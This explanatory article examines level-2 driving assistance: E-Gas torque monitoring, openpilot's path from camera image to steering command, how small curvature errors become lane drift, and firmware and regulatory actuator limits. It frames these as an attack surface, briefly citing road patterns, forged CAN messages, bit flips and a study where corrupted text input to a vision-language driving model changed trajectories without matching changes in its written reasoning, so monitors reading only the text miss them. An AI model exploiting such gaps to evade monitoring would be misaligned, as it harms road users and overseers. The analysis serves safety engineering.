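# AI perception in control of steering and engine in level-2 cars, and the attack surface it creates

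## Level-2 cars and the conventional control path

Level-2 driving assistance is software that both steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Many current systems rely on learned perception. A neural network trained on large amounts of driving data uses camera images to estimate where the lanes run, how far away the next vehicle is, or what path the car should follow. Other software then turns that estimate into steering, acceleration and braking within a fraction of a second. A pattern on the road surface, a forged message on the car's internal network or an altered model file could in principle interfere with this process and change how the car steers. Engineers call these entry points together the attack surface.

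Cars used electronic control long before they used neural networks. In most cars on the road, no cable links the accelerator pedal to the engine; a sensor reads the pedal and a computer controls the engine in response. This older electronic path, from pedal to engine and from steering wheel to steering motor, is the natural baseline for judging whether learned perception gives an attacker more to exploit or lets a compromise reach further.

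### What "level 2" means

SAE International, an engineering body that publishes vehicle standards, defines the levels by what the driver and the driving features each do. According to its explanatory chart (SAE International, 2022), a level-1 feature supports the driver with steering or with speed, and a level-2 feature does both. Lane centering steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, and adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead. Each is level 1 when it runs alone, and together they make a level-2 system. At either level the driver must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. At level 3 the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the person has to drive only when the feature requests it.

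Levels 2 and 3 therefore differ in the driver's duty. According to the version of the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a person using a level-2 feature is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". Hands-free operation does not make a car level 3. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, but a camera checks that their eyes stay on the road. Tesla includes the driver's duty to supervise in its product's name, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Openpilot, open-source software from comma.ai, is also level 2, but owners add it to a car themselves. It runs on a separate device that connects to the car's network and sends commands in place of the factory system's.

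Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent, does not count toward a car's level of driving automation. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), crash-avoidance features like this may accompany driving automation at any level. A level-2 car usually has it as a separate function.

The automation levels do not specify the technology a car uses. An adaptive cruise control built from a radar and hand-written control code has the same level as one that measures the gap to the car ahead with a neural network. "Level 2" therefore does not establish whether a car uses learned perception, or how directly a neural network's output controls the wheels.

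### The parts between sensor and wheel

A level-2 car senses its surroundings with cameras, often with radar, and sometimes with other sensors. The driver-assistance computer runs the neural network on their data to determine what the car should do. Separate control units usually drive the steering motor and the brakes. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes a reference layout in which one driver-assistance computer connects to all the sensors, and dedicated control units drive the actuators, the devices that move the car.

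These control units, or actuator controllers, are small computers. One runs the steering motor, another the engine or electric drive motor, and another the brakes. They existed before driver assistance and also respond to the driver's own steering and pedal inputs. Assistance features use the same units. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA describes the steering and braking systems as the foundation that carries out lane-centering commands. In a paper on electric power steering, Becker concludes that the safety of advanced assistance therefore depends in part on the safety of these underlying systems.

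The computers exchange messages over a shared network, most commonly the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. Each computer on the bus broadcasts short messages, and all the others can read them and pick out those they need. A message might contain the vehicle's speed, the position of the brake pedal or a request for a certain amount of torque (the turning force that the engine or motor delivers). In its original form, CAN gives the receiver no way to verify which computer sent a message.

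The two actuator systems that matter most for the baseline are electric power steering and the electronic throttle. Electric power steering adds a motor's force to the driver's effort at the steering wheel. In most cars a steel shaft still links the steering wheel to the front axle, so the driver can steer even if the motor fails. An electronic throttle replaces the cable that used to run from the accelerator pedal to the engine's air valve. Electric cars have no air valve, but they must also turn a foot movement into torque, and NHTSA's proposed rules define their "throttle" as the delivery of electric power to the drive motor. From here on, "engine" includes electric drive motors.

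### A pedal press, step by step

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020), a study for NHTSA, describes how an electric car responds to a press of the accelerator pedal. A sensor measures the pedal's angle and converts it into a voltage. The voltage goes to the powertrain controller, the computer in charge of propulsion, by a direct wire or over the bus. The controller looks up how much torque that angle stands for, then reconciles the driver's request with those from other systems, typically stability control and cruise control, to produce a single torque command.

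A second controller converts the torque command into an electric current, which determines how hard and in which direction the motor turns. It switches the transistors that feed the motor, measures the current and the motor's position and speed, and corrects the switching accordingly. In a petrol car, the engine computer instead controls the torque by setting an air valve, the fuel injection and the ignition timing.

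The pedal sensor is the only place where a single wrong reading would look exactly like a request from the driver, so carmakers duplicate it. The two sensors commonly have different voltage curves, for instance with one always at twice the voltage of the other. If their wires touch, the voltages become equal, and the controller can detect the fault at once. Duplication helps only when the sensors fail separately, so Becker and colleagues require that a fault in the power supply or communication path of one not affect the other.

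The example responses depend on the severity of the fault. If one pedal sensor fails, the car still accelerates, but torque builds more slowly and an amber light comes on. If both fail, the controller ignores the pedal and supplies enough torque to crawl off the road at a limited speed, and a red light comes on. Worse faults lead to zero torque. In one of the listed safe states, the powertrain controller stops accepting all input from adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking.

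Another safeguard applies when the driver presses both pedals. The controller estimates whether the driver wants to stop, based on the pedal positions and perhaps the speed and how long the conflict has lasted. If so, it overrides the accelerator. Becker and colleagues point out that faulty logic might let the controller accept a torque increase from another vehicle system while the override is active.

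Converting pedal angle into torque is a simple job, but the system can fail in many ways. The study found 1,048 possible causes for 95 unsafe control actions, and derived 202 example safety requirements. It rated uncontrolled propulsion at D, the most demanding grade in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety.

### The E-Gas check

Because a computer that calculates torque can get it wrong, German carmakers agreed on a common monitoring scheme called E-Gas, after the German for "electronic accelerator". According to *Sichere Software im Antriebsstrang* (Drenkhahn, 2017), a lecture by an engineer at the supplier Schaeffler, a working group of VW, Audi, Daimler, BMW and Porsche, together with suppliers, issued the first release in 2002. Fully duplicating the computer was too expensive for cars, so the group settled for a cheaper version of a known pattern, in which one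 piece of software performs a function and another monitors it.

*EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's blog post, describes the three levels of E-Gas, which are unrelated to SAE's levels. The first is the function software, which reads the inputs, calculates the torque and drives the actuators. The second is separate monitoring code that tracks the first level's inputs and outputs and triggers a reaction if they are inconsistent. The third checks the processor itself, because the monitoring code is unreliable if the processor computes incorrectly.

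*Safety concept in electronic throttle control of internal combustion engine controllers* (Gruenter, 2011), a Porsche patent, describes the second level in a petrol engine. The monitor calculates the highest torque that the driver's request could justify, then estimates the torque the engine is actually producing from measurements such as intake airflow and crankshaft speed. If the estimated torque stays above the permitted torque, the controller restricts the air supply, so the engine can no longer produce much power whatever the function software commands.

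It does not react to the first excess, since measurements are noisy and torque overshoots for harmless reasons. Under normal conditions the cut comes after about half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 14 metres.

Gruenter's patent addresses a weakness in that delay. In trials of the older method, a fault could go undetected for more than a minute when traction control was active. Traction control briefly reduces torque whenever a wheel slips, and these reductions could hide the excess torque. Gruenter's method uses a counter that rises at each check if actual torque exceeds permitted torque. If actual torque is lower, the counter falls by a fixed amount, but never below zero. The air supply closes once the counter passes a threshold.

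An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose the check runs every 10 milliseconds, the counter rises or falls by one each time, and the threshold is 50. If the torque stays above the limit, the counter reaches the threshold in half a second. If traction control pulls the torque under the limit at every sixth check, the counter gains five and loses one every six checks, so it reaches 50 after about 75 checks, or three quarters of a second. A timer that restarted at every dip would never reach the threshold. Gruenter reports 700 to 800 milliseconds in practical trials.

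At the third level, one chip tests another by sending it a set of inputs for which the right answer is known in advance. The second chip must return that answer within a fixed time, and a wrong or late answer counts as a processor failure. *Method and arrangement for the mutual monitoring of control units* (Bauer, 2003), a Bosch patent, describes such an exchange between two control units, each built in the same three levels.

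The arrangement is worth having because the levels are independent, and that independence is easy to lose. Drenkhahn recounts software experts' analysis of Toyota's throttle code after a fatal Camry crash in 2007. The probable cause in this account was a memory overflow that shut down one software task, which both calculated the throttle angle and triggered the fail-safe reactions. The watchdog timer should have detected the failure, but another part of the program kept sending it the regular signal, and the throttle stayed wide open. This reconstruction from source code falls short of proof, but it shows a clear design fault, since one error could disable both the function and its check.

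Engineers have since applied the idea beyond petrol engines. Texas Instruments (2023), a chip maker, recommends E-Gas as a trusted architecture for other uses if it suits their timing and diagnosis needs. *Research on Torque Management Safety Monitoring Control for Hybrid Vehicles* (2025) applies a driver-permitted torque limit to hybrids. For electric motors, the patent application *Electric Vehicle Motor Torque Safety Monitor* (2017) runs the check on a separate processor, which reduces or cuts off the motor's power when estimated torque differs too much from commanded torque.

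### Why such a check is possible

The torque check works because an engineer can specify the most torque the car should produce, given the pedal angle, the engine speed and any valid requests from other systems. The monitor calculates only this upper bound, so it needs less code than the function software, which must also account for fuel economy, emissions and smooth gear changes. Short code is easier to test exhaustively, and the E-Gas guidelines call for simple monitoring.

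Switching off the engine is also usually safe because, as Drenkhahn points out, the driver can roll to the side of the road and brake mechanically. A false alarm therefore ends the journey. An engine that could not be switched off safely would need a very different design.

The patent *Method and apparatus for electronic throttle monitoring* describes a monitor that processes the same inputs as the main controller, independently of it. Such a monitor catches calculation errors but not a bad reading used in both calculations, which is why the pedal sensors need their own cross-check. E-Gas was designed to protect against broken parts and programming errors, not intruders. An attacker who can forge a plausible request or rewrite the controller's software faces different obstacles.

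### The same idea in power steering

Power steering allows a similar calculation. A sensor on the steering column measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel. The steering controller uses that effort and the car's current speed to look up how much help to add, with more when parking and less on a motorway. Monitoring code can repeat the lookup and check that the motor pushes in the direction the driver is turning.

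Errors are harder to tolerate in steering, because it can go wrong in either direction and a car leaves its lane quickly. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) models a production-type steering controller from Thyssenkrupp in which each microcontroller has three redundant sensors. A sensor in the model can fail by shutting down, which is easy to notice, or by drifting, in which case it still delivers numbers that look reasonable. If those numbers get into the control loop, they can cause uncontrolled self-steering, the study's term for the motor turning the wheels against the driver's will.

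Switching off the steering motor is also a less safe fallback than cutting engine power. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because their power steering assistance could fail. Failure made the steering heavier, especially at low speed, and Quartz (2026) reports that regulators thought this increased the risk of a crash. Drivers still had a mechanical link to the wheels. Steer-by-wire cars have no such link, so they need redundant control paths and power supplies.

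### The baseline and what it leaves out

In the conventional control path, hand-written code alone turns driver input and simple sensor readings into actuator commands. People sometimes call this "software-only" control, meaning that no part of the command comes from a trained model, although a neural network is software too. Ordinary cruise control works this way, comparing a set speed with a measured one and adjusting the torque. The conventional path is not secure, as researchers showed in 2015 when they took remote control of a Jeep without needing a neural network.

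Driver assistance adds another source of requests to this path, and conventional safety work tends to stop at that point. Becker and colleagues assume that cruise control and other systems send correct torque requests, and exclude failures in those systems from their study. They list detecting faults in such requests as a general aim for the throttle system, but do not discuss how a maker would implement it. The E-Gas guidelines divide the work explicitly. According to *EGAS Architecture Concept*, the sender of a torque request is responsible for its content, and the engine controller checks that the message arrived intact and up to date. The new international guidelines in *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* cover only manual driving and exclude automated steering.

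That division is reasonable when the sender can verify its own output. A cruise control that works from two speeds can do this, but verification is harder for a lane-centering system that starts from a camera image. One high-definition image contains about two million pixels. No one has a formula that computes the lane's position from those pixels, so engineers train neural networks to do it. A monitor that independently recomputed the position would also have to interpret the road, using a second camera system, a radar or a map, each with its own errors.

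Engineers can use simpler monitors that put fixed bounds on a neural network's output, and actuator controllers do limit what assistance features may command. However, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a study of AI in electric-car batteries, states that a simple monitor can carry the whole safety burden only if it can intervene in every way the complex component might fail. Otherwise, the complex component still carries part of the burden. A bound on steering will stop a violent jerk of the wheel but not a gentle turn of two degrees to the left, which is correct on a road that bends left but takes the car out of its lane on a straight one. The command is the same in both cases, so a monitor would need the image to distinguish them.

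## How a camera image becomes a steering or acceleration command

Openpilot, comma.ai's add-on driver-assistance system, is a good system for tracing an image to the CAN bus because its code is public and comma.ai describes the changes in each release. In a cycle that repeats 20 times a second, cameras record a pair of images, and a neural network converts recent images into a planned path and an estimate of the vehicle ahead. Other code then derives steering and acceleration targets and packs them into messages for the car.

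### From images to a planned path

Openpilot uses two forward views, one narrow and one wide. According to comma.ai's release post *openpilot 0.9.9*, the network runs 20 times a second, but its input images are a fifth of a second apart. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the speed in most of the examples below, the car travels 1.5 metres between runs.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the current production model, Cinque, which they adapted for a driving competition held in simulation. Cinque has about 382 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Of these, 352.9 million are in the vision encoder, which compresses images into a shorter numerical description. Another 16.2 million are in a temporal transformer, which combines the descriptions of successive images and produces the plan. The other 12.5 million are in output heads, small networks that each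 estimate one thing, such as the position of the vehicle ahead.

The input consists of eight image pairs, the oldest of which is 1.4 seconds old. For each pair, the encoder produces 32 vectors of 512 numbers. The transformer receives these vectors instead of the images, so if the encoder loses a faint lane marking, it cannot recover the marking from that pair. More than 90% of the model's parameters are used to interpret images, and about 4% to decide where to drive.

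Comma.ai trains the two parts separately. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for an earlier model of the same kind. The vision network first learns from recorded drives to predict lane lines, road edges, the vehicle ahead and the car's own future path. The developers then freeze it and train a smaller network on its output. The smaller network predicts the same things and also the next action, which is a desired acceleration and curvature.

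Curvature measures how sharply a path bends. It equals one divided by the radius of the bend, so a curvature of 0.001 per metre means a radius of one kilometre, which is a gentle motorway bend.

Openpilot's screen shows the driver lane lines over the camera image, but Goff and colleagues write that the steering policy never uses them. The displayed lines can therefore be correct while the planned path is wrong. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the March 2026 release post, comma.ai has shipped models that steer without using lane lines since 2021. The estimate of the vehicle ahead is the only labelled output of the vision network that still affects driving, and it is used as a fallback.

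### From the plan to a CAN message

In older versions of openpilot, the network predicted the path that a human would drive, and a separate planner worked out how to get onto it. In each cycle, the planner simulated the car's motion over the next few seconds and searched for the commands that scored best under a hand-written formula, a method called model predictive control. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), comma.ai removed this planner from steering entirely, including from the training process. For speed control, it removed the planner only in Experimental mode. Chill mode still follows the car ahead with a hand-written policy.

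A 2024 version of the speed planner, published as *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, shows how such a policy works. It uses the driver's set speed, the car's current speed and the estimated state of the vehicle ahead, among other inputs, to compute speeds and accelerations for the next few seconds. In ordinary cruise mode, it allows less acceleration at higher speeds and even less in bends, where the tyres must also supply a sideways force.

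For steering, the controller needs a model of the vehicle to convert a curvature into a command the car accepts. *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model*, also from 2024, calculates the car's turning rate as curvature times speed. At 30 m/s, a curvature of 0.001 per metre means turning at 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees, per second. Another function calculates the steering-wheel angle from the curvature, speed and sideways slope of the road.

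The steering angle for this is small. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, the front wheels must turn by 2.8 × 0.001 = 0.0028 radians, ignoring tyre slip. With a steering ratio of 15, the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, so it must turn by 0.042 radians, or 2.4 degrees.

Some cars accept a steering angle and others accept only a torque. With torque, openpilot has to continually compare the car's response with the target and adjust. Its control code runs 100 times a second, five times for each output of the network. The response also lags behind the command. This delay includes computing time, the steering motor's reaction and the car's own response, and it differs even between two cars of the same model. *openpilot 0.9.9* introduced a program that learns the delay while driving.

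The last step is specific to each brand. Comma.ai's documentation page *What is a car port?* lists one file that reads the car's state from the CAN bus, another that works out how to carry out the requested actions on that brand, and a third that composes the messages. Separate safety code for each brand blocks or clips commands outside fixed bounds. The car's actuator controllers then apply their own limits.

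The code that runs after the network does not use the camera images. In cars with radar, the speed planner can also use radar, but the steering code has no comparable second source of data about the road.

### How directly a network can control the car

In the most indirect arrangement, a network passes lane and object estimates to a hand-written planner. Openpilot once worked largely this way. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies version 0.8.9, in which the network's lane geometry, lead-vehicle estimates and predicted path fed separate planners for steering and speed. Because these inputs have a physical meaning, an engineer can write simple code to reject impossible readings, such as one that implies the vehicle ahead moved 15 metres in a twentieth of a second.

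In a tighter arrangement, the network outputs a path or a curvature, and a simple controller follows it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) uses a very small version of this arrangement on model cars. The network takes the lower half of a camera image and outputs the coordinates of one target point. The controller converts the horizontal coordinate into a steering angle with a linear formula, and the vertical coordinate influences the speed. The motor code limits how far and how fast the commands can change, but the choice of where to go comes entirely from the network.

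A network can also output steering, throttle and brake commands directly instead of a path. *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) converts such commands into paths with ordinary vehicle formulas, such as the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two wheels on each axle as a single wheel. Goff and colleagues calculate the actions that would produce a given path. Since each form can be converted into the other, a path output adds protection only if some other code checks the path before the controller follows it.

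Vision-language-action models take in text as well as images. Nvidia's Alpamayo models output a trajectory and a short written chain of reasoning, such as slowing down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. A controller still has to follow the trajectory, so the network controls the actuators no more directly than one that outputs only a path. However, an attacker might reach the additional text input, and a monitor might read the written reasoning.

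That explanation would be a useful check if it determined the trajectory. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the text input of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 and found only a weak correlation between changes in reasoning and changes in trajectory. Sometimes the reasoning changed and the path did not, and sometimes the path moved a long way with little change in the reasoning, which a monitor that read only the text would miss.

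Openpilot currently occupies two of these positions at once. Its steering follows the network's output in both Chill and Experimental modes. Its speed control depends on a hand-written policy in Chill mode and on the network's acceleration output in Experimental mode. Comma.ai plans to bring the network's speed control into Chill mode too, and *openpilot 0.11* reports that users of the test version already prefer Experimental.

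Carmakers publish far less about their networks, so it is hard to classify their systems with any confidence. Comma.ai describes Tesla's steering and speed interfaces as more precise than those of other cars, and openpilot uses the same actuators as Tesla's own software when an owner installs it in a Tesla. But these details concern only how the car carries out commands, not how Tesla's software produces them.

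### How much the hand-written code contributes

Gao and colleagues changed the code around a network, kept the network the same, and measured the effect. Their software follows the network's path but calculates the speed separately, as the lowest of three values: a cruising speed, the highest comfortable speed for the bend ahead, and the speed that openpilot's own car-following code allows behind the vehicle in front.

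They ran the adapted network in 433 simulated scenes built from recordings of real roads. With the full set of rules, the car caused a front collision in 15 scenes. Without the rule about the vehicle ahead, it did so in 76. When they instead passed the network's plan straight to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32 scenes. That controller was set to match the planned positions by any available means, so when the plan required more braking than the car could deliver, the controller used the steering instead.

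The counts would differ on a real road, because the other vehicles in these scenes replay recorded movements and do not react. But the comparison uses the same network and scenes throughout, and one simple rule has a large effect. Even a small amount of ordinary code can prevent many crashes, or cause some if it is badly designed.

The rule has a security limitation because it gets the position of the vehicle ahead from the same network that produces the path. It slows the car when the plan is too fast for the traffic, but it has no other source for the traffic's position if the network gets it wrong.

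### How a small steering error grows

Suppose the network's curvature is slightly wrong and everything else works perfectly. A car on a curved path accelerates sideways at its speed squared times the curvature. An error in curvature, Δκ, therefore produces an unwanted sideways acceleration of v² × Δκ, where v is the speed. If the error stays constant for a time t, the car drifts by

½ × v² × Δκ × t²

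At 30 m/s, with an error of 0.001 per metre, the sideways acceleration is 900 × 0.001 = 0.9 m/s², roughly a tenth of gravity. The drift grows with the square of time and of speed:

| Time | Drift at 15 m/s | Drift at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.03 m | 0.11 m |
| 1 s | 0.11 m | 0.45 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.25 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 s | 0.45 m | 1.8 m |
| 2.5 s | 0.70 m | 2.8 m |

A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. With the steering wheel turned only the 2.4 degrees calculated above, the car reaches the lane line after about 1.4 seconds at 30 m/s, or about 2.7 seconds at 15 m/s. That angle is close to the gentle two-degree turn that a fixed limit on steering cannot rule out.

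A single wrong output has almost no effect because it lasts only a twentieth of a second. In that time, the car moves about a millimetre sideways and gains a sideways speed of 4.5 centimetres per second, which a later correction can easily remove.

An error that lasts one second is more serious, even if it then disappears. By the end of that second, the car is 0.45 metres off its path and moving sideways at 0.9 m/s. If the following commands only matched the curvature of the road, the car would keep drifting across the lane and be 1.8 metres off its path 2.5 seconds after the error began. It has to steer the other way to return.

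### A misread gap in cruise control

Errors in distance develop differently, because the driver's chosen gap provides a reference point. A simple cruise control might keep a gap of 4 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.25 seconds. At 30 m/s, that is 4 + 37.5 = 41.5 metres. This is realistic, since an owner's manual on ManualsLib gives 42 metres at 65 mph (29 m/s) for its middle setting.

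Suppose both vehicles travel at the same speed and the controller requests 0.05 m/s² for every metre of difference between the actual and desired gaps. The true gap is 30 metres, which is 11.5 metres too short, so the correct command is to decelerate at 0.58 m/s². If the network estimates the gap at 45 metres, the gap appears 3.5 metres too long, and the controller commands an acceleration of 0.18 m/s². The controller works correctly in both cases, but the wrong distance makes it speed the car up instead of slowing it down.

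The immediate effect is mild. After three seconds the car has closed the gap by 0.8 metres, whereas correct braking would have widened it by 2.6 metres. The danger is that the shorter gap leaves less time to react if the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

Real systems have more protection than this rule. At 30 m/s, the 2024 openpilot planner would cap acceleration in ordinary cruise mode at about 0.7 m/s². As of v0.9.8, the driving model can also withhold positive acceleration in Chill mode (*github commaai/openpilot v0.9.8*), so a misread gap alone may no longer be enough to speed the car up. But the same model produces both the distance estimate and this check, so one misleading scene could affect both. A radar distance measurement would be more independent.

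### When later images correct the error

The drift calculation assumes that neither the driver nor the system responds to the drift, but the car's movement changes the next image. If the car drifts left, the centre of the lane appears further to the right, and a good network then outputs a curvature that steers the car back towards it. With accurate images and a well-trained network, random errors in single frames mostly cancel out.

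A network does not automatically learn that ability to return by imitating good drivers. In recordings of people driving on a long, straight road, the car is nearly always close to the centre, and a driver who is 10 centimetres to one side usually carries on straight. A network that predicts the most likely human path will do the same. Gusts of wind or rounding errors can then shift the car further, uncorrected, until it is in a position that hardly ever occurs in the recordings.

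Goff and colleagues call this a compounding effect. To counter it, they train the smaller network in simulation, where its own mistakes change the images that follow. A separate model with access to later parts of the recorded drive supplies the correct answer, a path from the car's current, wrong position back to a good one. During this training, comma.ai adds disturbances to the steering, acceleration and time delays, which *openpilot 0.11* describes as essential for real roads.

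Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that such training substantially reduces failures. They counted a scene as failed if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 metres from its route. The unmodified openpilot network failed 247 of the 433 scenes, partly because it has no route input and cannot turn at intersections. After further training on recorded human driving, the network failed 91 scenes, leaving the road or the route in 56 of them. Training on its own mistakes reduced the failures to 35, and the car left the road or the route in 16 of those.

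Front collisions stayed at 15 throughout the second step. The training included examples of steering back but none of slowing down, so only the network's steering improved. A network that recovers well from drifting sideways may therefore be no better at recovering from excessive speed.

Even a network that recovers well cannot always remove a persistent error. Suppose the car corrects its position with 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration for each metre it is off centre, while the constant curvature error described earlier pushes it the other way at 0.9 m/s². The two balance when the car is 0.9 metres off centre, so feedback stops the drift but leaves the car just over the lane line. A controller that also added up the offset over time could bring the car back to the centre if it measured the offset correctly.

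If the measurement is wrong, feedback makes the car follow the wrong target accurately. If the network places the lane half a metre too far left in every image, the car moves left until it appears centred, and the following images give no sign of the error. The same happens with the misread gap. If the network always adds 15 metres, the controller settles at an apparent gap of 41.5 metres when the true gap is 26.5. At 30 m/s, the car is then 0.9 seconds behind the vehicle ahead instead of 1.4.

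The cause of an error therefore matters more than its size in any one image. A reflection that lasts for a single frame is usually harmless. A misleading pattern on the road can stay in view for seconds, and altered network parameters affect every image until someone reloads the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues note that a fault in a computer's memory flips a bit in an instant, but the damaged parameter remains in use.

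The network's memory can also prolong a brief error. A bad image pair stays among Cinque's eight inputs for more than a second. In *openpilot 0.9.7*, comma.ai began feeding the network's previous curvature back in as an input. This made the steering smoother and more precise in bends, but it also lets one wrong output influence the next.

Steering delay lengthens the time the error goes uncorrected. If the car takes 0.4 seconds to respond to a change in the scene, the error of 0.001 per metre moves it 7 centimetres at 30 m/s, and the car is moving sideways at 0.36 m/s when the correction begins. The correction must cancel that sideways speed before it can reduce the offset.

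All of this limits what one can learn by comparing a network's output with recorded drives, image by image. A closed-loop test, in which the car's response changes what its cameras record next, can give a very different result. Among the driving networks that Gao and colleagues compared, the one that scored highest on the original version of a recorded-data benchmark ranked third or lower on every closed-loop benchmark. Among similar variants in their own experiments, the one trained longer on recordings predicted positions most accurately but also had the largest increase in collisions and departures from the road.

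## The limits that steering, drive and brake controllers set

When later images do not correct an error, the next protection is a set of limits on the network's commands before they reach the wheels. In a car with openpilot, comma.ai's safety firmware and the car's own steering, drive and brake controllers enforce these limits. Commands from factory systems also pass through the car's controllers, but carmakers rarely publish the limits.

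### Openpilot's safety firmware

The firmware runs on a separate small computer, the panda, which connects the openpilot device to the CAN bus. According to the documentation of *opendbc*, comma.ai's public code library for communicating with cars, the panda sends nothing after it powers up until other software selects a safety mode. Within that mode, a yes-or-no variable determines whether the panda lets control messages through.

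The driver sets this permission variable to yes by switching on cruise control and to no by cancelling it. Comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* adds that pressing the brake pedal must always cancel permission immediately. Without permission, even a full-left steering command from the network has no effect on the car.

With permission, the firmware also limits the size of commands. In 2018, comma.ai set these targets for every supported car:

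- Acceleration stays between +2 and -3.5 m/s².
- After a completely wrong steering command, the driver has at least one second before the car deviates significantly from its path.
- The driver can overcome openpilot's steering with less than 3 newton-metres (Nm) of extra torque. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, that is a pull of about 16 newtons at the rim, or roughly the weight of 1.6 kilograms.

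How the firmware meets these targets depends on the car. If the car accepts a steering torque, the firmware can limit the torque, how quickly it builds up, and how much of it may oppose the driver. For example, if the driver pulls right against a command to steer left, the firmware can reduce the leftward torque. For Toyotas that accept a steering angle, openpilot's code has limited how fast sideways acceleration can change to about 2 m/s³ (metres per second squared, per second) as steering builds up and 3.5 m/s³ as it unwinds, so the car can straighten faster than it can turn.

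Comma.ai's current documentation page, *Safety*, keeps the general principles but gives fewer numbers. For actuator limits, it refers to ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. Its only figure is that maximum steering should take 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. The +2 m/s² limit remained in Toyota code written after 2018, where openpilot itself requested no more than 1.5 m/s².

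The rule for the accelerator pedal has also changed. In 2018, pressing the accelerator or the brake ended openpilot's control, but *Safety* now lists only the brake pedal and the cancel button as ways to end it. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot already let drivers press the accelerator without switching assistance off.

Comma.ai tests this small body of code far more strictly than it could test a network with hundreds of millions of parameters. *opendbc* describes automated checks for violations of MISRA C, a set of coding rules for safety-related software, and unit tests for each supported car variant. Every line of the safety code must run in at least one test. These checks and tests are good evidence that the code enforces the limits as written, but they don't show that the limits suit every road.

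Owners can also replace the firmware, because the code is public. Comma.ai bans users from its servers if their modified version weakens driver monitoring or the checks for excessive steering and acceleration. The ban discourages careless changes but would not stop an attacker who could already install new firmware.

### Limits in the car's own controllers

A power-steering motor delivers around one horsepower and can put more torque on the steering wheel than a driver can resist. Makers of steering systems therefore give driver assistance its own type of command, with a torque limit that usually depends on the car's speed. Openpilot uses these commands, so it also benefits from the makers' limits and testing.

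A car's controllers limit some actuators more than others. In early openpilot support for Hondas, the steering controller held assistance to a very small torque, regardless of the torque requested. The brake message allowed full braking, so openpilot's firmware had to limit braking to a quarter of the maximum, or about 0.3 g (3 m/s²).

Tightening the steering torque limit to contain wrong commands also weakens correct ones. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of lane-keeping behaviour in production cars, includes cars that strayed from the lane centre or left the lane on sharp bends. It attributes this partly to torque limits that makers such as Volkswagen impose for safety. Even if the network plans the right path, the limit may prevent the steering motor from applying enough torque to follow it.

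### What the UN regulations allow

Many countries, though not the United States, apply vehicle regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Regulation 79 on steering (UNECE, 2019) requires the maker of a lane-keeping system to specify the highest sideways acceleration at which the system can keep the car in its lane. For passenger cars, that value may not exceed 3 m/s². The rate at which sideways acceleration changes, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³, which allows a change of at most 2.5 m/s² in that time.

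The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. On the 38-centimetre wheel, that force produces a torque of 9.5 Nm, about three times openpilot's 2018 target. Most adults can apply it with both hands on the wheel, but a driver whose hands are in their lap must first take hold of the wheel.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which roughly correspond to level 2. It has the same basic steering limits but allows lateral acceleration above 3 m/s² only if the system informs the driver, the car does not exceed the speed limit that the system has determined, no warning about an inattentive driver is active, and the car remains controllable.

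| | Openpilot, 2018 | Openpilot, current documentation | UN Regulation 79 | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | At most 2 m/s² | Refers to ISO 15622 | No limit for lane keeping | Must be "manageable" |
| Slowing down | At most 3.5 m/s² | Refers to ISO 15622 | No limit for lane keeping | Must be "manageable", with exceptions for safety |
| Steering | 1 s before a significant deviation | 0.9 s to move 1 m sideways | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s², or more under conditions |
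| Override at the wheel | Less than 3 Nm | No figure | At most 50 N | At most 50 N |

### What a limiter lets through

A command limiter checks how large a command is and how fast it changes, but not whether it suits the road. Moving a car one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds takes a constant acceleration of 2 × 1 / 0.9², or about 2.5 m/s². The curvature error from the previous section produced 0.9 m/s² at 30 m/s, which is 36% of that, so a limiter set at 2.5 m/s² would allow it. By the earlier drift formula, the error takes the car to the lane line in about 1.4 seconds.

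A larger error can also stay within the limit, and a metre of drift is enough to take the car over the lane line. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) simulates a Tesla Model 3 that is 2.164 metres wide with its mirrors, in a lane 3.5 metres wide. When centred, the car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side. Accelerating sideways at 2.5 m/s², it would reach the line in about 0.73 seconds, so the limit gives the driver time to react but does not keep the car in its lane.

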